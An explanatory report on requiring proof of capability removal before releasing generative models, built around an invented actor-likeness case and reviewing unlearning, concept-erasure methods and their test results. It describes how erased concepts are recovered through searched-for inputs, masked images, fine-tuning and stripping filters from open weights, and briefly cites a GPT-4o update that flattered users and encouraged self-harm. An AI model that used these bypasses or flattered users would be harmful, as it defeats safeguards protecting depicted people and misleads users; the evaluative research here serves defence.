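# Removing capabilities from generative models as a condition of release

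## What it means to remove a capability before release

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from very large collections of examples. The breadth of those collections makes the models useful, but it also enables them to do things their developers never wanted, such as depicting a real person naked, reproducing a song lyric or explaining how to make a pathogen. Capability removal is the attempt to take away one such ability while leaving the rest of the model intact. A capability here means anything a person can make the model produce with a stated amount of effort, whether or not the model produces it by default. Regulators, courts and developers could each require proof of removal before a model is sold or posted online for download, but whether they should depends on what such proof can establish.

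In an invented case, a company called Pellam has built an image model, and an actor, Ida Marlowe, has complained that strangers use it to make pictures of her. Pellam modifies the model and announces that it can no longer depict her. The company bases this claim on a test in which staff typed a thousand prompts containing her name, and a face-recognition program matched none of the resulting pictures to her. The test covered only one version of the model, those thousand prompts and one matching program. Pellam's staff have seen the results, but Marlowe has only a press release. Nobody has tried describing her without using her name, or giving the model half a photograph of her and asking it to fill in the rest.

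The unrelated pictures also don't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of her face. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image model also returns a coherent picture when given a meaningless string of letters. You can't always tell from a model's pictures whether it has lost a concept or only avoids it.

### Training, weights and access

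An image model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, software repeatedly compares the network's output with real examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples to give it general knowledge, and post-training, which refines the result. Fine-tuning, one of the main tools of post-training, is further training on a small set of data. A user steers the finished model with a prompt, usually a written request, which does not change the weights.

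The model doesn't store Marlowe's face in any one place. Training on her photographs changed many weights slightly, and those weights also help to draw other people, so nobody can cleanly locate a single training picture in them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a record and delete it.

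Pellam can release its model in two main ways. It can host the model, keeping the weights on its own computers while users send prompts through an app or a programming interface. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider range of options, from models that nobody outside the company can access to releases that include the training data and code. One of these options falls between hosting and publishing the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes its behaviour without giving them the weights.

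A host can log requests, ban customers and replace the model. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with open-weight releases, which developers cannot recall. Suppose someone discovers after release that a misspelling of Marlowe's name makes the model generate her face again. Pellam can fix the fault for every user at once if it hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, it has to post a corrected version and hope that people switch. Download sites can remove the old version, which hinders casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it.

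### Where a developer can intervene

Pellam has four options. Before training, it can filter the data by deleting pictures of Marlowe. After training, it can attempt post-hoc removal, called concept erasure in image model research, which changes the weights so that the model loses the ability. It can also use refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on examples of declined requests. In an image product, a language model that reads the request before passing it on may do the declining. Finally, Pellam can put separate programs around the model to filter out prompts with her name or pictures with her face. These filters have to recognise Marlowe to work, so the complete system may still contain the knowledge even if the model has none, as Bogen and colleagues observe of Spiderman.

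| Intervention | What Pellam changes | What a user who holds the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data | Teach the model her face from new photographs |
| Post-hoc removal | The weights | Search for prompts that still work, or fine-tune the ability back |
| Refusal training | The weights | Fine-tune the refusals away |
| Prompt and output filters | Software around the model | Run the model without them |

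Once a model's weights are released, users can trivially disable its filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it remains after release, but it is easily weakened. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally erode it. Removing a capability after training also changes the weights, but Bengio and colleagues judge that developers have so far found such removal hard to make robust.

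Data filtering has the best record. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering a language model's training text made the model more than ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. The filter removed text about biological hazards, a whole field of knowledge. Casper and colleagues read the wider evidence as favouring filters for an entire scientific domain over filters for a niche topic, and one actor's face looks closer to a niche topic. Even when a filter covers a whole field, removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some weights of a filtered model without changing its outputs, and fine-tuning then restored the missing material nearly as fast as in an unfiltered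 model.

Casper and colleagues state that a user can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only make this harder. Restoring a model's ability to depict a film actor is probably easy, because anyone can collect her photographs and train a LoRA adaptor, a small add-on file of weight changes that specialises a model without retraining all of it. The ability that remains after removal is the residual capability. A measurement of it means little unless the tester also reports the elicitation, the deliberate effort made to bring the ability out.

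### Forgetting data and removing a concept

Machine unlearning began with a narrower request than Marlowe's, in which a person asks a company to delete her data, including its effect on a model it has already trained. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part that the company must forget, and *D*∖*F* the rest. Ideally, the result is a model that could have come from training on *D*∖*F* alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a method as unlearning *F* if training on *D* and then applying the method to forget *F* produces the same distribution of models as training on *D*∖*F* from the start.

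Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a version that tolerates approximation. Write *U* for the unlearned model and *R* for a model retrained without *F*. For every set *B* of possible models,

Pr(*U* ∈ *B*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*R* ∈ *B*) + δ,

and the same must hold with *U* and *R* exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the match is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

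Retraining from scratch meets the definition by construction, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models. Bourtoule and colleagues regard it as a certificate to the data owner. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that training on different sets of data can produce the same weights. The weights alone therefore cannot prove that a given photograph was absent, and a developer could claim to have forgotten *F* without changing the model. They conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure, by verifying that the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Marlowe would need someone to inspect both the model and how Pellam trained it.

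But she asked Pellam to stop the model depicting her, not to forget particular files, and that request doesn't settle which files belong in *F*. Captioned portraits do, but film posters, crowd scenes with her in the background, fans' drawings and photographs of a sister who resembles her are arguable. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman, where a narrow *F* leaves much behind and a broad one removes material that nobody objected to. Each choice of *F* gives a different retrained model, so none is the obvious standard.

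Even if a model perfectly matches one retrained without images of Marlowe, that might not resolve her complaint. Generative models combine what they have learned, so a model that was never trained on images of her may still draw her from a detailed description or a photograph that the user supplies. Such a model would meet the strict definition and still have the capability. Heavy editing, on the other hand, might leave a model unable to draw her but quite unlike anything retraining would produce, so it would fail the strict definition.

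Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, therefore stop using the retrained model as the reference. Instead, whoever requests the removal must specify which requests count, how to judge whether the target is present in an output, and what the model must still do well. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) score from 0 to 1 how clearly the target appears in output *y* to request *x*. Removal succeeds if the average of *h* stays below a chosen limit in every listed family of requests, with as little damage as possible to everything else. For Marlowe, the families might include her name, misspellings of it, her best-known roles and uploaded photographs. A face matcher could compute *h*, and the model should still draw other actors, including those who look like her. Someone has to choose both the families and the limit, because the mathematics does not determine them.

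### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues consider much of what researchers call unlearning in generative models to be suppression, which stops a capability from showing in outputs but leaves whatever produces it in the weights or the system. They count filters as suppression, along with most methods that edit a trained model. Marino and colleagues would call any method that changes a model's parameters unlearning, and exclude only filters. Under either definition, an edit that its maker describes as removal may turn out to be suppression when testers try to elicit the capability. Testers who fail to bring it back have shown only that those particular attempts failed.

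Suppression is sometimes enough. If Pellam hosts the model and its filters work, Marlowe gets most of what she wanted, and Pellam can fix gaps in the filters as people find them. Suppression is a poor solution once users have the weights, and it may not address a dispute about what the model contains, such as a photographer's claim that the weights store copies of his portraits. Claims about what a model contains need different tests from claims about what it produces. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, groups them by whether they test a model's responses or its parameters.

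### The five parts of a release condition

A release condition is a requirement that a model must meet before its developer publishes or sells it. It has five parts: the capability, the threshold, the evidence, the verifier and the consequence of failure. Pellam's announcement roughly describes the capability and gives a little evidence.

Naming the capability means choosing what to protect. "Depicting Ida Marlowe" covers political cartoons of her as well as fake nudes, so a developer who wants to keep the cartoons could narrow it to "depicting Ida Marlowe naked." "Depicting any real person naked without consent" cannot be defined by a list of names, and no test of the picture can determine whether the person agreed.

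The threshold sets how much residual capability is tolerable, and at what level of effort. Sampling cannot prove that none remains. If a thousand prompts, drawn at random from users' requests for Marlowe, produce no picture of her, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, or about 3,000 pictures over a million such requests. Legislators can set a threshold above zero. The EU's AI Act, as Marino and colleagues note, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Tse and colleagues argue for more conservative thresholds for open-weight models, because the developer cannot rely on safeguards at the point of use to reduce some of the risk.

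Evidence has to match the way people will use the model. Determined prompting may be a fair test of a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues call for additional testing of open-weight models, since bad actors can fine-tune them and strip their protections. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests the safety case as a suitable format. A safety case is a document that sets out a precise claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two.

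Pellam could verify the removal itself or use third-party verification, which means testing by someone other than the developer, with stated access to the model. How much the result can show depends largely on that access. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot attempt fine-tuning, and one who never sees the training records cannot check the procedural claim that Thudi and colleagues describe.

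If Pellam fails to meet the condition, it might have to delay the release, pay a fine or offer the model only as a hosted service. An order to withdraw open weights would not remove copies already downloaded, so a consequence meant to keep the capability out of circulation must take effect before release.

### Four legal forms

Under prior approval, Pellam cannot release the model until a public authority has examined the evidence. Pellam bears the burden of proof, but the authority must set a test and a threshold in advance, even for abilities that are hard to define, such as reproducing a likeness.

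A market ban with a safeguards defence forbids providers to sell or publish systems that do a certain thing, unless the provider shows that it put adequate safeguards in place. It doesn't require anyone to examine the system before release. The EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent is of this type. Pellam would decide for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, and would learn whether an authority agreed only if one investigated. Because the defence requires only reasonable measures, it can also succeed when the system still has the banned capability.

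Under liability after harm, a court considers the matter only once pictures exist and Marlowe sues. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the capability is absent. The court asks what happened, who caused it and perhaps whether Pellam took reasonable care. Because removal and suppression are both imperfect, Bogen and colleagues urge judges and policymakers to set realistic expectations of a developer's best efforts. They also describe the most drastic remedy, an order to destroy the model. Such an order would reach only the copies that Pellam controls. If a stranger had fine-tuned Marlowe's face back into the model, the court would have to divide responsibility between the stranger and Pellam.

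Pellam can also set its own condition for release. Bengio and colleagues report that AI risk management is still mostly voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is a recent example of a voluntary policy. It covers general-purpose models whose capabilities in risk-relevant domains approach the frontier, so Pellam's image model would probably fall outside it. CFG objects that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer followed its own policy, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

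## Erasing a concept from an image model, and what tests find afterwards

A release condition in any of these forms is of little use if developers cannot meet it. For image models, the main technique is concept erasure, which researchers have developed and tested intensively since 2023. Most of the tests below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model from 2022. Later models may behave differently, so the scores are a better guide to how each method tends to fail than to what would happen to Pellam's model.

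### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, software takes real pictures and mixes random noise into them, anywhere from a light speckle to complete static. If *x*₀ is the picture and ε the noise, the mixture at step *t* is

*x*ₜ = √αₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* increases. (This ε has nothing to do with the tolerance in the definition of unlearning.) The network receives the mixture, the step number and the picture's caption *c*, and outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the software actually added.

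To draw a new picture, the program starts from random noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts part of the estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network. After about 50 rounds, a picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

The prompt affects every round. A text encoder turns its words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and parts of the network known as cross-attention layers use the embeddings to link words to regions of the picture. The program then amplifies the prompt's effect through a procedure called guidance. In each round the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

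guided estimate = ε(*x*, *t*) + *w*[ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε(*x*, *t*)].

Here *x* is short for *x*ₜ, ε(*x*, *t*) is the estimate without a prompt, and *w* is the strength of the guidance, often 7.5. Suppose the network estimates one value in the image as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, so the prompt shifts the estimate by 2.25 instead of 0.3.

### Training a model away from a concept

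Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed this guidance and trained the reversal into the weights. They wanted the edited model to produce a picture less often the more strongly the original model associates that picture with the unwanted concept:

P_new(*x*) ∝ P_old(*x*) / P_old(*c* | *x*)^η.

P_old(*c* | *x*) is the probability, according to the original model, that picture *x* shows concept *c*, and η sets how heavily that counts against it. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. But Bayes' rule rewrites P(*c* | *x*) in terms of P(*x* | *c*) and P(*x*), and the slopes of the logarithms of those two quantities correspond to noise estimates that the network already makes. The goal therefore becomes a target for training:

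ε(*x*, *t*) − η[ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε(*x*, *t*)].

In this expression, *x* is a half-finished, noisy picture, *t* is the step it has reached, and *c* is a short text naming the concept, such as "nudity". The term ε(*x*, *t*) is the original model's noise estimate with no prompt, and ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) is its estimate when the prompt is *c*. The bracket is what the concept adds to the estimate, and η sets how strongly the target subtracts it. Both estimates come from a frozen copy of the original model. Training adjusts a second copy until its estimate for *c* matches the target.

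With the numbers above and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the estimate without a prompt stays at 0.2, guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. The shift caused by the prompt has changed from +2.25 to −2.25, so naming the concept now steers the picture away from it.

The method, ESD, needs no photographs because the copy being trained generates its own half-finished pictures. The edit takes a thousand small updates, and its effect depends on which weights they change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' names. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts regardless of the wording, which makes it suitable for removing nudity, since many prompts that produce nude pictures never mention it.

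"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-u on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from the original model and 134 from the edited one. It flagged 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered explicit images out of the training data. For artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21 and those by ESD-x 1.12. Even real works by the artist averaged only 3.85.

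Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's images of other things. At η = 1 the edit removed 83 per cent of the nudity and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. At η = 10 it removed 92 per cent and cut accuracy by 34 per cent. Whole classes of object were even harder to erase. Across ten models, each edited to remove one class, average recognition of the removed class fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent, and that of the other nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. The model edited to remove churches still drew recognisable ones 54 per cent of the time, and some of these pictures showed the buildings without their crosses.

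Gandikota and colleagues tested the edit by measuring what the model drew from written prompts. These experiments could not establish what someone with the weights could get the model to draw, but the researchers concluded that users could not circumvent the edit even with that access. If they were right, an edited model would be safe to publish, and Pellam could meet a release condition with one short training run.

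### Editing the text layers directly

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through many small adjustments, whereas a closed-form edit calculates the new weights in a single step from a formula. The best-known example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE). Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unstable Unlearning* that UCE alters the cross-attention layers so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a generic phrase such as "a person". The model still draws somebody, but the name no longer determines whose face appears.

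Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *MACE* (2024), set out the mathematics of such an edit. Let *W* be one of the matrices in a cross-attention layer and *W*′ its replacement. Each *e*_f is an embedding to redirect, *e*_g is the embedding whose effect it should take on, and the *e*_p are embeddings to leave alone. The edit chooses *W*′ to minimise

Σ‖*W*′*e*_f − *We*_g‖² + λ Σ‖*W*′*e*_p − *We*_p‖².

The left-hand sum is small when the redirection works, the right-hand sum is small when everything else stays as it was, and λ sets the balance between them. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

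*W*′ = (Σ *We*_g*e*_fᵀ + λ Σ *We*_p*e*_pᵀ)(Σ *e*_f*e*_fᵀ + λ Σ *e*_p*e*_pᵀ)⁻¹.

MACE, short for mass concept erasure, applies the formula to the words around a name rather than the name itself. Stable Diffusion's text encoder passes information from each word to the words after it, so "smiling" in "Ida Marlowe smiling" carries some trace of Marlowe. Such traces can be enough to produce the concept. After removing them, MACE trains a separate LoRA adaptor for each concept to weaken the name's influence on the regions of the image where the concept would appear. The training focuses on the later steps of image generation. The early steps lay out a face that could still be anyone's, so changing them to erase Bill Clinton would also damage pictures of Bill Murray. Another closed-form calculation then merges the adaptors into one set of weights.

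In their largest test, MACE's developers erased 100 celebrities and checked 100 others meant to be retained. A face detector that had recognised more than 99 per cent of the original model's portraits now recognised 4.3 per cent of those of erased celebrities and 84.6 per cent of those of retained ones. The merging step accounts for much of this balance between erasing and retaining. When the developers combined the adaptors by simple averaging and trained them without the emphasis on later rounds, the detector recognised only 0.08 per cent of the erased celebrities' portraits, but also only 32 per cent of the retained celebrities' portraits.

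The balance worsened as the list grew from 10 names to 100, and the developers expect difficulty with thousands. If every performer could ask for removal, the list could quickly grow that long.

### Avoidance and destruction

ESD and UCE both change how the model responds to a concept's name, but they may not remove the model's visual knowledge of the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues address this question and distinguish two possible effects of an edit. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it, but could still generate it if guided there another way. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but images of it have become so improbable that the model generates something similar instead.

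A model that merely avoids churches should still draw one when tested in a different way, whereas a model that has lost the concept should fail every test and should probably also lose some neighbouring concepts. Lu and colleagues applied seven methods to ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tested the results with several independent probes. One searches automatically for inputs that still trigger the concept. Another gives the edited model either a picture with a part masked out or a half-finished picture from the original model, and checks how it completes the picture. A third adds extra randomness while the picture forms, which widens the range of possible results.

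The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that should have survived.

| Method | Plain prompts | Searched-for inputs | Half-finished pictures | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
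| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, the kind of test that Pellam ran, but they differ on inputs found by search. UCE and ESD-x behave like avoidance, as does RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on any embeddings that still regenerate the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept's pictures less likely, comes closest to destruction. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the concept, then moves the original weights the opposite way. It also resisted most searches. However, the methods that resisted best did the most harm to unrelated concepts.

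No single test would have found everything that survived erasure. STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them, held up well when testers searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, but it reproduced the concept in a fifth of the half-finished pictures it was given to complete. The task-vector model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* from the visible part of Van Gogh's painting. Searching for inputs recovered the most on average, but in some cases, such as churches, adding randomness brought back what the searches had missed. The testers made several attempts with added randomness and kept the picture closest to the concept, so those scores don't measure how often the models would fail in normal use.

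Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, as expected if the concept had been destroyed, while the ESD models produced a wide variety of images. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can mislead, since a model that only avoids a concept may also produce the same substitute each time.

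None of the 13 concepts was a person or nudity, the two that matter most to the laws in this field, so the ranking may not hold for them. If a release condition accepts results from plain prompts alone, a developer can pass with any of the seven methods, including one that still produces the concept in more than two thirds of targeted attempts.

### Sexual and violent content

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison for nudity in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tested ten methods in 13 configurations on nudity, violence and horror, using 5,637 prompts from four collections, including I2P and posts from the message board 4chan. Three experts labelled 8,015 pictures that the unedited model generated from these prompts, and judged 42.3 per cent unsafe. The offensiveness of a prompt poorly predicted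 whether the picture would be unsafe. The 4chan posts were by far the most toxic as text but led to the fewest unsafe images, often because they expressed opinions without describing anything visible. A filter that looks only for offensive words would therefore block many harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

The researchers needed an automatic judge for the edited models' pictures, so they compared four detectors with the experts' labels and chose the closest match. They then measured the erasure proportion,

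EP = (*N*_original − *N*_edited) / *N*_original,

where each *N* counts the unsafe pictures from one version of the model. An EP of 100 per cent means that none remained, and a negative value means that the edit made matters worse. As a check on damage they also had each model illustrate 10,000 ordinary captions, and computed the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated pictures departs statistically from real photographs. Lower values are better.

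| Method | EP, ordinary prompts (%) | EP, adversarial prompts (%) | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 91.8 | 96.1 | 33.4 |
| AU | 70.6 | 94.0 | 22.2 |
| MACE | 33.5 | 85.0 | 51.2 |
| UCE | 26.1 | 45.6 | 33.7 |
| ESD-u | 5.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

The adversarial prompts came from an automated tool that looks for wordings likely to defeat a safeguard. They were no easier than the ordinary prompts. The scores are higher because each model in the adversarial test had to lose only one theme, while the models in the ordinary test had to lose all three at once.

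SLD-Max has the best erasure scores but is of no use for an open-weight release. SLD, or Safe Latent Diffusion, steers each picture away from unsafe content during generation, without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues call this post-hoc correction, though this report classes it as suppression, and they warn that a user can bypass it with a simple code change. Among methods that do alter the weights, AU performed best on both sets of prompts. It uses adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly looks for prompts that defeat the current edit and trains the model against them. This took about ten hours on one graphics processor, compared with roughly two minutes for UCE, according to Chen and colleagues.

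ESD-u's 5.4 per cent is far below the 83 per cent reported by its inventors, Gandikota and colleagues, but they erased only nudity. When Chen and colleagues did the same, ESD-u removed 64 or 72 per cent on the I2P prompts, depending on which list of keywords defined nudity. Its score on those prompts fell to 6 per cent when they erased nudity, violence and horror together from one model. They used each method's recommended settings throughout, and they suspect that ESD-u needs separate tuning for every concept. A developer could honestly quote any of these figures for ESD-u, so a condition that demands a percentage must also define the concept and the scope of the edit.

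MACE's results also differed between its developers' test and an outside one. In the developers' test on explicit content, detections on the I2P prompts fell from 743 to 111, and the FID was 13.4, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.0. In the test by Chen and colleagues, MACE had the worst FID of the 13 configurations, and its pictures matched their captions least well. The FID values are not directly comparable, because one team used 30,000 captions and the other 10,000, and MACE's developers erased four phrases where Chen and colleagues erased fourteen. Even so, a method's ranking on picture quality can go from first to last when another team chooses the task.

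Chen and colleagues checked whether models trained to erase nudity had lost only exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks, or exposed skin in general. A method called SalUn, which learns from both safe and unsafe pictures, suppressed feet, armpits and bellies more than the regions it targeted, probably because training on nude pictures led the model to treat the whole body as nudity. Such a model could pass a nudity test but be useless for swimwear advertisements or medical illustration.

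Amara et al. (2025), in *Erasing More than Intended?*, studied this kind of spillover across more than 100 concepts. They looked at concepts that resemble the erased one, usually appear paired with it, or are related in meaning. Erasure often suppressed or distorted these related concepts. Erasing Marlowe could similarly affect actors who look like her or share her name, and they have no say in Pellam's decision.

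### When ordinary fine-tuning brings a concept back

All the tests so far examined an edited model as its developer left it. But owners of image models routinely fine-tune them to add a new product or improve a style. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that these updates can undo an earlier erasure even when no one intends to recover the concept, an effect they call concept resurgence.

Researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each edited model on random pictures from the same general field, excluding the erased content. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with a film character (Iron Man), objects such as cars and ships, and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The figures below are for version 1.4 and give the percentage of pictures in which a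 detector found the erased content. The unsafe column has no entry for SDD because erasing unsafe content with that method left the model unable to produce usable pictures.

| Method | Celebrities, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | n/a |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
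| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff had removed the celebrities completely by this measure, but an update that contained none of them restored more than two thirds. Erased objects also returned, with EraseDiff going from 0.2 to 99.5 per cent. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37 per cent of pictures. Some models produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else. After fine-tuning, one drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

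UCE barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to its direct mapping from a specific name to a general category, which later training seems to disturb very little. UCE was the most durable method here but, in the test by Lu and colleagues, also the most vulnerable to adversarial inputs found by search. These results are compatible because UCE firmly redirects the name but leaves the layers that generate the image unchanged. Its stability on unsafe content means little, since two thirds of that content had survived the edit. UCE would do well under a release condition that tested only for resurgence but would fail one that tested only for adversarial inputs.

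To explain resurgence, the researchers analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. Let *C* be the set of directions in the model's internal space that represent the erased concept, and *S* the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. Even if the erasure was perfect, the part of the training push that falls within *C* has a size of at least

2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ(*S*, *C*),

where γ measures how far the two sets overlap. Portraits of other actors involve many of the same features as portraits of Marlowe, so some overlap is likely. A further bound shows that even a small push can cause a large change in the weights along directions in which the training pictures vary little. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. The formula guarantees somewhat less than that, because γ is a worst-case measure and equals zero if even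 one direction in *S* misses *C* entirely. Whether the result extends to real, non-linear models also remains open, as they acknowledge, so the measurements are the stronger evidence.

Resurgence creates a problem for hosted models as well as open ones. If Pellam erases Marlowe in January and fine-tunes the model on fashion photographs in June, the January test results no longer apply to the model customers are using. With open weights, a small business could fine-tune a model and bring back unsafe content without knowing that anyone had removed it. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer in that case owed users a permanent erasure or whether responsibility passes to the business, but they do not answer the question.

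### How method developers have responded

The most successful response has been to train the model against attacks. STEREO and AU both do this, and independent testers confirm the benefit. Inputs found by search recovered an erased object or style from STEREO 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for ESD-x. AU removed 94 per cent of unsafe pictures under adversarial prompts, compared with 24 per cent for ESD-u. However, STEREO loses accuracy on unrelated concepts, and AU takes a long time to train. Neither was among the seven methods that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested with fine-tuning, so these results show resistance to adversarial inputs but not to later training.

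Other developers have tried to reduce the side effects. Most methods replace an erased concept with a fixed substitute, such as an empty prompt or a broad category. The edit pulls the model towards that substitute, so a poor choice can affect other concepts too. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a procedure that instead searches each concept's closest neighbours for a suitable substitute, and repeats the search as training proceeds.

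*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a proposed defence against fine-tuning called IMMA, which modifies a model's weights before release so that later attempts to teach it an unwanted concept work poorly. This would complement erasure, which deals only with what the model can already do.

Some recent methods are called erasure but leave the model's weights unchanged. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the image at intermediate stages of generation and corrects it if the unwanted concept is appearing. Because the method examines the image rather than the prompt, unusual wording should matter less. The paper reports that it generates images 10.9 per cent faster than SLD. It could work well in a hosted product but, like any filter, gives no protection once users have the weights.

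Autoregressive image models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, so erasure methods designed for models that generate images by removing noise do not transfer directly. *Obliviate* (2026) adapts negative guidance to three autoregressive models, Liquid, EMU3-GEN and Janus-Pro. The results again depend on the strength setting η. On Liquid, values between about 2 and 3 removed much of the target while keeping picture quality close to the original. On EMU3-GEN, higher values erased more but damaged quality markedly, and on Janus-Pro, stronger guidance brought diminishing gains. The trade-off that Gandikota and colleagues measured in 2023 therefore also appears in autoregressive models, and the right setting has to be found for each model.

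Benchmarks have also become more demanding. *EMMA*, from 2026, scores five erasure methods on 13 measures, across objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material. It includes lookalikes that should survive the edit, checks for bias by gender and ethnicity, and prompts that describe the target indirectly. Existing methods still do poorly on the indirect prompts, which Pellam never tried.

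## Filtering the training data compared with removal after training

Every method in the previous section starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. Filtering the training data avoids that problem, but the developer has to decide before training what to leave out, usually long before anyone complains. The best direct comparison of the two approaches is in language models, where *Deep Ignorance* trained the same model with and without text on biological threats, added a defence to some versions after training, and then tried to put the knowledge back.

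### The filter and its cost

Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK government's AI Security Institute led the work. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with extra scientific papers and question-and-answer text.

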